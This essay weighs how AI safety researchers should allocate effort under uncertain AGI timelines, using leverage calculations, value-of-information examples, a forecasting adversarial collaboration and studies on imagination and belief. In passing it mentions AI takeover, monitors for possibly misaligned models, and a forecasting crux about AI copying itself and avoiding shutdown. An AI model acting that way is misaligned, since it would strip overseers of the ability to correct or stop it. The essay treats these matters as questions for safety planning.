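In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that experts disagree too much about AI timelines for anyone to plan around a single date. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do far too little of this, and he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

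Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a comment on Ord's essay that most people in the field should focus on short timelines. He accepts broad uncertainty about timelines but thinks work on early AGI has more leverage, partly because it is more neglected. Researchers can also target their work better when the world they are preparing for resembles the present one. Mara can test her monitor on models that may be close relatives of the first AGI, whereas Jonas has to guess what engineers will be building in fifteen years. Greenblatt also thinks that people reason better about concrete, nearby problems, and that worlds with early AGI are more dangerous, so there is more harm for safety work to prevent.

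He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Those probabilities require leverage ratios of only 3 and 1. The required ratio can change quickly. When Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had just raised his probability of such automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which lowers the required ratio from 5.7 to about 2.4.

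The argument from danger is weaker than it looks, because a high risk may be one that nobody can reduce. In a standard model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, usually logistic, as effort increases. On a logistic curve, the gain from a little extra effort is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the current chance of success. That product is 0.25 when *q* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. If late AGI would go well 90% of the time and early AGI 50% of the time, the same extra effort is worth nearly three times as much in the early case. If early AGI would go well 1% of the time, the effort is worth about a ninth as much as in the late case. Greenblatt says his argument depends on his views about risk. Delaney points out that people who think disaster is very likely may have reason to work on longer timelines, where they have a better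 chance of success.

Delaney also lists option value as a reason to prepare for early AGI first. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, someone who prepared for it can still change plans, but if it has, someone who didn't prepare cannot get the missed years back. This argument is weaker for projects whose steps have to happen in order, such as building a research community or negotiating some treaties. Overall, Delaney tentatively suggests planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI, but admits that this is very simplistic.

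Applying any of this advice requires knowing how people now divide their effort. Ord says the full portfolio of work is hard to know, and Delaney proposes that somebody analyse it. Their colleagues have different impressions of it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should instead push AI companies or governments for a pause or much slower development. Jurkovic and Ord could both be right, because Ord would count work that is useful in three years as short-term, while Jurkovic would consider it too late. If few people are now lobbying for a pause, Jurkovic's advice may be good for the next person who hears it, but it would get worse as more people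 followed it.

### What a later date would change

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill give considerations on the other side in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They argue that more time lets people working on AI risk gather money and colleagues and understand the problem better. More time may also change how much is at stake. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is how much it reduces the probability of one, multiplied by how good the future would be without one, so the work achieves less if a dictator then seizes power.

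Each of them multiplied four probabilities to estimate how good that future would be. Every probability in their table is conditional on AI not taking over and on the conditions in the rows above it being met.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
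| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both think the future would be most valuable in the 2035 scenario, though Taylor's estimate for the 2027 scenario is nearly five times MacAskill's. Taylor values the 2035 future 29% more than the 2027 one, and MacAskill values it 54% more. They think very fast progress in 2027 could give a few people overwhelming power, and that by 2045 China would be more likely to lead, which they expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone should prefer to work on 2027 if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29–54% more there. If 2027 has a probability of 0.2 and 2035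 has a probability of 0.8, they would need to reduce the risk by 5.2 to 6.2 times as much in 2027, compared with 4 times if the two futures were equally valuable.

Taylor and MacAskill describe several of the inputs as guesses, and say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about which timeline to work on. But multiplying the factors is sound, and people who compare only how much they can reduce the risk of takeover leave out one of them.

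The growth argument needs more care than Forethought gives it. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and another eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But Cotton-Barratt's second model shows why growth may not favour later dates. If Jonas's contribution grows only as fast as the field, it stays the same fraction of a larger total, and with logarithmic returns that fraction is worth the same as before. A later date helps him only if his contribution grows faster than the field, or if he can do something that is impossible at a small scale.

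Funders may be in the second position. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because there is too little time to train people and start projects. If AGI arrives later and progress is slower around then, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and stay under human control. They therefore suggest that funders focus on AGI arriving closer to 2035, and that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on earlier arrival dates.

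Funders still need to think about when to spend even if AGI is expected later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a model for funders. For a problem of medium difficulty, the model's best schedule beat constant spending by 39% when the median date for AGI was 2030 and by 12% when it was 2050. The model handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most for later dates because outsiders have longer to contribute.

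Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that work on making the future better if AI does not take over focus on later AGI dates, such as 2045. They are unsure whether such work could achieve more or less if AGI comes late, but it is worthless after a takeover, which they think is less likely when people have longer to prepare. Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to this counterargument, but he does not currently agree that most effort should go to such work or that it has more leverage when AGI comes late.

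### One career choice, worked through

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, considers someone who is deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. Suppose the degree would make them 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, the result is a tie. Without the degree they have seven years of ordinary work, and with it they have five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven.

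tlevin objects that a person's influence does not stop on the day a particular AI appears. People will make important decisions both before and after that, so tlevin spreads "decision importance" over the years, using rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The second row below multiplies those figures by tlevin's guesses at leverage: 3 before 2029, 1 until the end of 2036 and 1/3 afterwards. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

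| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

A person who skips the degree scores 100. In the first row, the student loses the 15 points before 2029, gets 63 instead of 45 over the next eight years and keeps the last 40. The total is 103, so the degree is slightly better. In the second row, the student loses 44 points, gets 60 instead of 43 and keeps 13. The total is 73, so skipping the degree is clearly better. Both calculations slightly exaggerate what the student misses, because some of the decisions before 2029 will have been made before the course starts.

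tlevin warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. The conclusion can survive a large error in them, however. With the other figures unchanged, the degree loses whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. The multiplier for the years after 2036 cannot change the decision at all, because the degree has no effect then. The 40% matters more. At tlevin's multipliers, a degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would break even.

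Ord does a simpler calculation for a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have and has to be only 1.25 times as good as something equally useful at any date. This calculation leaves out leverage. If early worlds have the same 1 in 5 probability but six times the leverage of later ones, they account for 60% of the expected value of work that is equally useful at any date. The book then keeps 40% of its value and has to be 2.5 times as good. Ord recognises this, and says that neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

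Ord still thinks some long projects are worth doing. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he allows that a five-year project might lose half its value, but says this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. A project like that would also overcome the handicap of 2.5. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord's example is a success, and someone starting an organisation today has to average over those that fail as well, so the result may be well below 10 times.

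Ord wants the field as a whole to cover every plausible date, and each person to specialise in the one they are best placed to affect. The earlier calculation led to a similar split, in which 60 of 100 researchers worked on P and nobody had to work on both.

### Results that outlive their premise

The rule so far rests on the assumption that a programme is worthless if its premise is false. Greenblatt expects work premised on short timelines to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, and thinks work premised on long timelines tends to be less useful if AGI comes early. A programme's *salvage value* is the share of its results that stays useful if its premise proves false, and even a small salvage value can change the decision to pursue it.

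Suppose early AGI has a probability of 0.2. Mara's monitor would do 3 units of good if AGI came early, and Jonas's theoretical project would do 1 unit if it came late. The monitor's expected value is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the theoretical project's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the theoretical project is better. But if the monitor would keep a tenth of its value, 0.3 units, when AGI comes late, its expected value rises by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to 0.84, which makes the monitor better.

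Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that theoretical work may also have salvage value. If AI systems start doing alignment research in a few years, people will need to direct them, and will do this better for research directions that people already partly understand. Even "hopelessly incomplete research agendas" could then help, because the AI systems could quickly finish work that would take people decades. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theories of decision-making and agency, which have few immediate uses.

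A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that half a theory is probably better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from monitoring existing models and from policy. If the theory is mistaken, passing it on could entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument for continuing their work. People who build monitors have the same motive to believe that their work will transfer to later AI.

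In this example, which project is worth more depends on how much of its value the theory loses when AGI comes early. If the theory keeps a tenth of its value, its total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the monitor is still worth more. If it keeps three tenths, its total is 0.86, and the theory is worth more. The two projects are worth the same if the theory keeps a fifth. Nesov gives no figure, and Charbel-Raphaël offers the factor of ten without a calculation.

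Others questioned whether anyone would finish the research. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one commenter argued that AI agents will pursue only the directions that the leaders of AI companies respect. Another answered that outsiders can use publicly available models for whatever research they like, and a third replied that companies will keep most of the computing power. Even if AI agents do complete a theory of how to align AI, it is of little use if those agents are misaligned and nobody can check the result, so Jonas might do best to work first on ways of recognising a correct answer.

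Work on a premise that turns out to be false can also be worse than no work at all. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large programme to prepare for AI arriving early might look silly if it didn't, and make it harder to get attention for the risk from AI that arrives later. Ord has the same worry about people who give a date in their warnings.

### Hard and easy alignment

Researchers who disagree about how difficult alignment is can use the same rule. The hard view is that capable AI agents will by default pursue goals people do not share and destroy what people value. The easy view is that some of the assumptions behind that prediction are wrong, and that improved versions of present methods may be enough. A researcher who thinks the hard view is probably right might still work as if alignment were easy, reasoning that everyone is doomed if it is hard.

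Suppose that researcher gives the hard view a probability of 0.8. Work that assumes alignment is easy is then the better choice only if it has more than four times the leverage of work that assumes alignment is hard. The "doomed otherwise" argument in effect assumes that work on the hard problem has no leverage, which would make work on the easy view the better choice however unlikely that view is. But a researcher with even a modestly promising plan for the hard problem should not accept that assumption. If a year of work would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 percentage points in the easy world and by 0.1 in the hard one, the expected gains are 0.06 and 0.08 points, so the hard problem is the better choice.

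Work that assumes alignment is easy may also have less leverage than it seems, because an easy problem might be solved without any one person's help. On the logistic curve, a small push does as much good when the chance of success is 5% as when it is 95%. The researcher would then choose only by how likely each world is, which again favours the hard problem. A plan that relies on several convenient assumptions is less likely to apply than any one of them is to be true.

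An expected gain of 0.1 percentage points does not require much optimism about the hard problem. A researcher could think it 90% likely that nothing they do would help, and 10% likely that a year of their work would add one percentage point.

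## When is it worth reopening the argument about the premise?

Mara has so far taken her probability of early AGI as given and asked what to do about it. She could also try to improve it by arguing with Jonas, studying forecasts or gathering new evidence. Work on the monitor has to wait while she does this, so she needs to know how much better she can expect her decision to turn out if she learns more before making it. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*.

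### What certainty is worth

Suppose a conditional programme yields 100 units of good if P is true and nothing if P is false, while an alternative yields 30 either way. If P has a probability of 0.4, the programme's expected yield is 40, so a researcher who learns nothing more should choose it.

Now suppose somebody can tell her for certain, before she chooses, whether P is true. With probability 0.4 she hears that it is true, and gets 100 from the programme. With probability 0.6 she hears that it is false, switches to the alternative and gets 30. Her expected yield is

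0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58,

so certainty is worth 58 − 40 = 18.

Certainty benefits her only when it makes her switch. If the probability of P is 0.9, she would switch one time in ten and gain 30 each time, so certainty is worth 3 on average. If P is unlikely enough, she starts on the alternative and gains 70 by moving to the programme when she learns that P is true. At a probability of 0.1, certainty is worth 7.

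In general, certainty is worth 30 × (1 − *p*) when *p* is above 0.3 and 70 × *p* when it is below. Its value peaks at 21 when *p* is 0.3, where the two options have the same expected payoff. The location of the peak depends on the payoffs, so it need not be at even odds, where she is most unsure whether P is true. Certainty is worth only 15 there. If the alternative yielded 80 instead of 30, the peak would move to *p* = 0.8.

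### What a fallible debate is worth

No debate with Jonas will give Mara certainty. Suppose that a debate favours the correct answer 60% of the time, whether P is true or false, and that she again starts with a probability of 0.4 for P. The debate favours P with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If it does, her probability for P rises to 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31. The programme's expected yield is then 50 or 31, both more than 30. She would choose the programme either way, so the debate has no value for her decision, even though it would change her beliefs.

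A debate that is right 80% of the time goes against P with probability 0.56, and P's probability then falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. The programme is now worth only 14, so she switches. With the debate, her expected yield is 0.32 × 100 + 0.56 × 30 = 48.8, which makes the debate worth 8.8. If P's probability starts at 0.4, a debate has to be right more than about 61% of the time to be worth anything.

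| Probability of P | Value of a debate that is right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 8.8 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Researchers should therefore reopen a premise when their decision is close and the inquiry could change it. A weak debate helps only someone who is almost indifferent between the two projects. At a probability of 0.9, even the better debate can't change the choice.

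Debating also takes time. If Mara's output falls in proportion to the time she spends debating, then at 0.4 the better debate is worth up to 18% of her time, or about six months of a three-year programme. But she gets this benefit only once, because she would learn almost nothing new if Jonas repeated the same arguments next month.

Evidence about a premise is worth more to a whole field than to one researcher. If a hundred researchers face Mara's decision and would all act on one person's findings, those findings are worth a hundred times as much but take no more work to produce. A field can therefore sensibly pay a few people to study a premise full time while everyone else rarely discusses it. A field can also respond to weak evidence by moving a few people, whereas Mara has to choose one project, but the gain from doing so is usually small. With the logarithmic returns and leverage ratio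 of 6 used earlier, raising P from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the best share of effort for work that builds on the premise only from 80% to 86%.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

The 60% and 80% are invented. There is some evidence on how far debate moves people who disagree about AI, most of it from an experiment in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024). The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

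The institute asked the two groups to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two summarised each other's views before proposing cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

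| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. But the project's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives people's reasons, and many had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said that in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public had responded to AI more strongly than expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought a takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they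 did not clearly move in either direction.

Few people would change their work because of shifts this small. Under the leverage rule, someone whose estimate falls from 25% to 20% needs four times the leverage, rather than three, to justify working on the risk. That changes the decision only for people whose leverage is between three and four times. The leverage required for the median sceptic fell from 999 times to about 832.

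Misunderstanding does not explain the result, since participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

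Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Two months of discussion about AI is unlikely to change such general habits of thought.

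Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but for how much an answer would change somebody's forecast rather than how much it would improve a decision. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Resolving the disagreement over the probability would therefore not change that person's choice of policy.

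The experiment is better evidence about committed people than about undecided ones. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their views through a 2022 forecasting tournament on the same question. A student who has not yet picked a project may be much easier to persuade and much closer to indifferent.

Scholars who can run a study together seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars asked about such joint projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned a theory, but often learned when each side's theory held. Mara and Jonas could run such a study on her monitor, but not on when AGI will arrive.

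### Opponents with the same near-term forecasts

Another attempt to find a crux failed for a different reason. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a two-day workshop with the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and Larsen, Kapoor, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Narayanan revised it until it represented their views.

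The article lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern *strong AGI*, defined roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Both teams expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and agreed that it would stop being one if that happened within a decade. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only just agreed, since its three members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both teams also expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

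Their remaining disagreements were mostly about what would happen later. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory and will need feedback from real-world use, which will limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other team thinks automated AI research will speed up progress dramatically.

Some decisions don't require settling this dispute. Both teams support alignment research, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if alignment fails. Mara's monitor is such a control, so she has support from both sides. The dispute matters more for deciding how many of her colleagues should work on alignment itself. The *AI 2027* team expects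 other controls to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman, so it thinks solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI.

Agreement between opponents is also weak evidence that they are right. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. If mathematics counts as science, both teams were wrong by more than two years, and looking for points of disagreement would not have revealed the mistake.

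### Patel's change of mind

The same mathematical results helped change Patel's view of AI timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After three months of rethinking, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

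Patel was struck by how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a month before he wrote, an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted the Olympiad gold for 2035 and experts for 2030. The 2025 win should therefore have changed both groups' views.

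He also had evidence from inside Anthropic, where METR spent three months embedded. METR concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks there was twice as fast as a year before, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Patel credits his change of mind to debates on and off his podcast as well as to events, and Larsen worked with him on significant parts of the essay. Someone could conclude from the proofs only that AI is good at proofs, so Patel needed an argument for why they matter to AI research. He thinks mathematicians mainly want new concepts, to which AI has so far contributed little, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistently trying many ideas should therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

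People can accept the events and still reject this argument. Two weeks later, Erdil still thought an intelligence explosion within three years was unlikely. Patel himself has kept part of his old position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls that he spent a year and a half arguing that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, and he still thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

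One person's change of mind is an anecdote, and people whose views stay the same seldom write essays about it. But larger groups have changed their views too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. These figures do not separate the effect of events from the effect of argument, but the shifts came during rapid AI progress and were far larger than any the adversarial collaboration produced on risk.

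Kokotajlo and Erdil now disagree about the near future in a way the two teams did not in 2025. When Patel asked for predictions for 2027, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, while Erdil expected AIs that can beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They will probably learn more by waiting a year than by debating again, though a year is a third of the time Mara thinks she has.

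### Brundage's case against timeline research

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued more generally for leaving the question alone in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He suspected that people in effective altruism were spending too much time on timelines, though he had worked on them himself and thought some people with special skills should continue.

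He doubted that more research would change many beliefs. Surveys, books and official reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and slightly more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone who still dismissed it. Policymakers could act without a consensus anyway.

He also doubted that changed beliefs would change what people did. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would become much better at producing language and images. They were right, but being right did not help them prepare much. They still had to study each system's risks, some of which he thinks nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations. Much of the work he thought most important was worth doing on any reasonable timeline, such as assessing risks more rigorously, getting competent people into companies and governments,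 and starting serious regulation. After about a decade in AI policy, he had seen few cases where more confidence about timelines would have helped much.

Brundage added that effective altruists might damage their reputation if they seemed to spend too much time speculating, but he considered this his weakest reason. His main argument fits the calculation above. If research on a premise rarely changes people's minds, and those who change their minds would still do the same work, the research has close to zero value.

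He said he would reconsider if someone gave realistic examples of timeline differences, within a reasonable range, that led to substantially different policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives one kind of example from wargames in 2024, where participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had before it arrived. This shows that beliefs about timing affect policy recommendations, but not that better forecasts would have improved them.

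Individual careers provide clearer examples. The student considering a two-year master's degree should enroll under some plausible timelines and not under others. The review calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. That may be true of a government department, but a student who starts the degree in January 2027 would still be studying if AGI came that year.

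Brundage's concession has also become more important. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away rather than a hundred, but thought most decisions would be the same across a more reasonable range of timelines. His 2022 example of a view in that range was that AGI would probably come this century but not in the next few years. Now that Hassabis expects it within three years, the range includes the short extreme, where Brundage agreed that timing matters.

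The joint article from 2025 supports him on the policies it lists, because both teams want them whether timelines are short or long. But it doesn't list a pause in AI development, which would sacrifice a great deal if short timelines are wrong and might be necessary if they are right. Somebody deciding whether to campaign for a pause has much more to gain from a better forecast than somebody drafting audit rules.

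### Which parts of the premise can be tested

Even when a forecast would matter, nobody knows how reliable an expert debate about AGI is. Forecasters' accuracy on other questions is measurable, but no forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved, so Mara cannot tell whether a debate with Jonas is right 60% or 80% of the time. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past predictions that had failed. The review rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones.

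The review also separates several questions that people tend to argue about together, including how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. Adoption figures might eventually help answer this question, but the review finds that current figures fit both fast and slow views. Many people have quickly started using AI, but its effects on total output have been hard to find, as electricity's were for decades. Mara and Jonas could therefore study these figures for a month without either changing their mind.

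Mara and Jonas would do better to ask how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rapid rise in the share of research that AI does would make fast progress more likely, though companies might need more automation just to maintain their current pace. The companies hold the most informative records, such as internal productivity measures and logs of code changes, so Mara and Jonas cannot settle the question by arguing. They can read the results when an outside group such as METR gets access.

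## How does an assumption come to be treated as a fact?

While Mara waits for that evidence, she spends every working day reasoning as if AGI were three years away. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.7 a year later. She may have learned something about AI in the meantime, or she may only have got used to the idea. Under the leverage rule, her project must have more leverage than the alternative to be worth choosing at 0.5, but at 0.7 it can be worth choosing with less than half as much. If she has only got used to the idea, she could therefore stay on the wrong project.

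Confidence in an assumption can grow without new evidence, both in people's minds and in written work. A planner who combines several plausible assumptions can end up with an implausible plan, and an author who cites someone's guess can leave out the word "perhaps".

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

In the simplest demonstration, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined before the 1976 US presidential election that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game,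 but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. Asking some students in each experiment to explain the outcome as well had no further effect.

A year earlier, Lee Ross and three colleagues had used a task closer to research. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes how participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have, say, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but still judged it more likely than people who had not explained it did. Mara may likewise come to believe her premise even if she begins her papers with "suppose".

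Carroll thought people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Derek Koehler proposed another reason in a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). People who explain an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect the alternatives. On Koehler's account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true, as Mara's job does, is enough to make them more confident in it.

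Sometimes the extra confidence is justified. If Mara had thought that early AGI would need a scientific breakthrough, and then worked out in detail how companies could build it without one, she should consider early AGI more likely. But the extra confidence of Carroll's students was not justified, because Carter's and Ford's chances had to add up to almost 100%, and imagining a victory could not be a good reason to raise both.

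In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested how repeatedly imagining an event affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students in Boston listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers randomly combined these into prompts for 90 encounters that might happen within five years. A student might have to imagine something unpleasant happening with a particular friend at a baseball stadium, involving a phone. The students imagined each encounter once. The next day they imagined half of them three more times, then imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 (very implausible) to 5 (very plausible).

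| Encounter | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 0.72 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | no reliable effect |

Here *d* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the individual students' shifts. By that measure the effects are large, but even after four rounds the average ratings were below 3, the middle of the scale. Repetition made unlikely encounters seem less unlikely, but only when they were emotional. Losing control to AI is presumably more like the negative encounters than the neutral ones. The repeated encounters seemed more detailed to the students and came to mind more easily, even though the researchers had told them not to add details.

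Other experiments, which Hirt and Markman list, found the same bias in judgments about sport, social theories and people's own performance. In one, participants who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later. Imagining can also change behaviour, as when homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. But a list of published successes may leave out experiments that failed, and nobody in these studies spent years on a premise or knew its subject as well as Mara knows AI. That knowledge may well matter, because Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) conclude that people believe more strongly in an imagined event when it is consistent with what they know about their own lives. An expert could therefore be harder to sway, or easier to sway if everyone she works with already expects AGI soon.

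*AI 2027* is a mildly reassuring case. It gives a vivid account of very fast AI progress, but in 2025 all three members of the team that wrote it had median dates for strong AGI later than 2027. Nobody knows what dates they would have given if they had never written it. Surveys would not easily show whether working on a premise makes people believe it, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs preparing for it. Mara's colleagues could therefore have shorter timelines than Jonas's even if the work had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

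### One convenient assumption after another

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, criticised an argument he kept encountering from people with plans to prevent this. They admitted that a plan relied on a doubtful assumption, then said that everyone was doomed if the assumption was false, so they might as well treat it as true. The alignment researcher in an earlier example worked as if alignment were easy because of this argument.

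Yudkowsky's main practical objection was that people do not stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume it away too. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less probable, and most people who reason this way do not keep track. He wrote that if there were a good argument for staking everything on something improbable, a person could use it only once.

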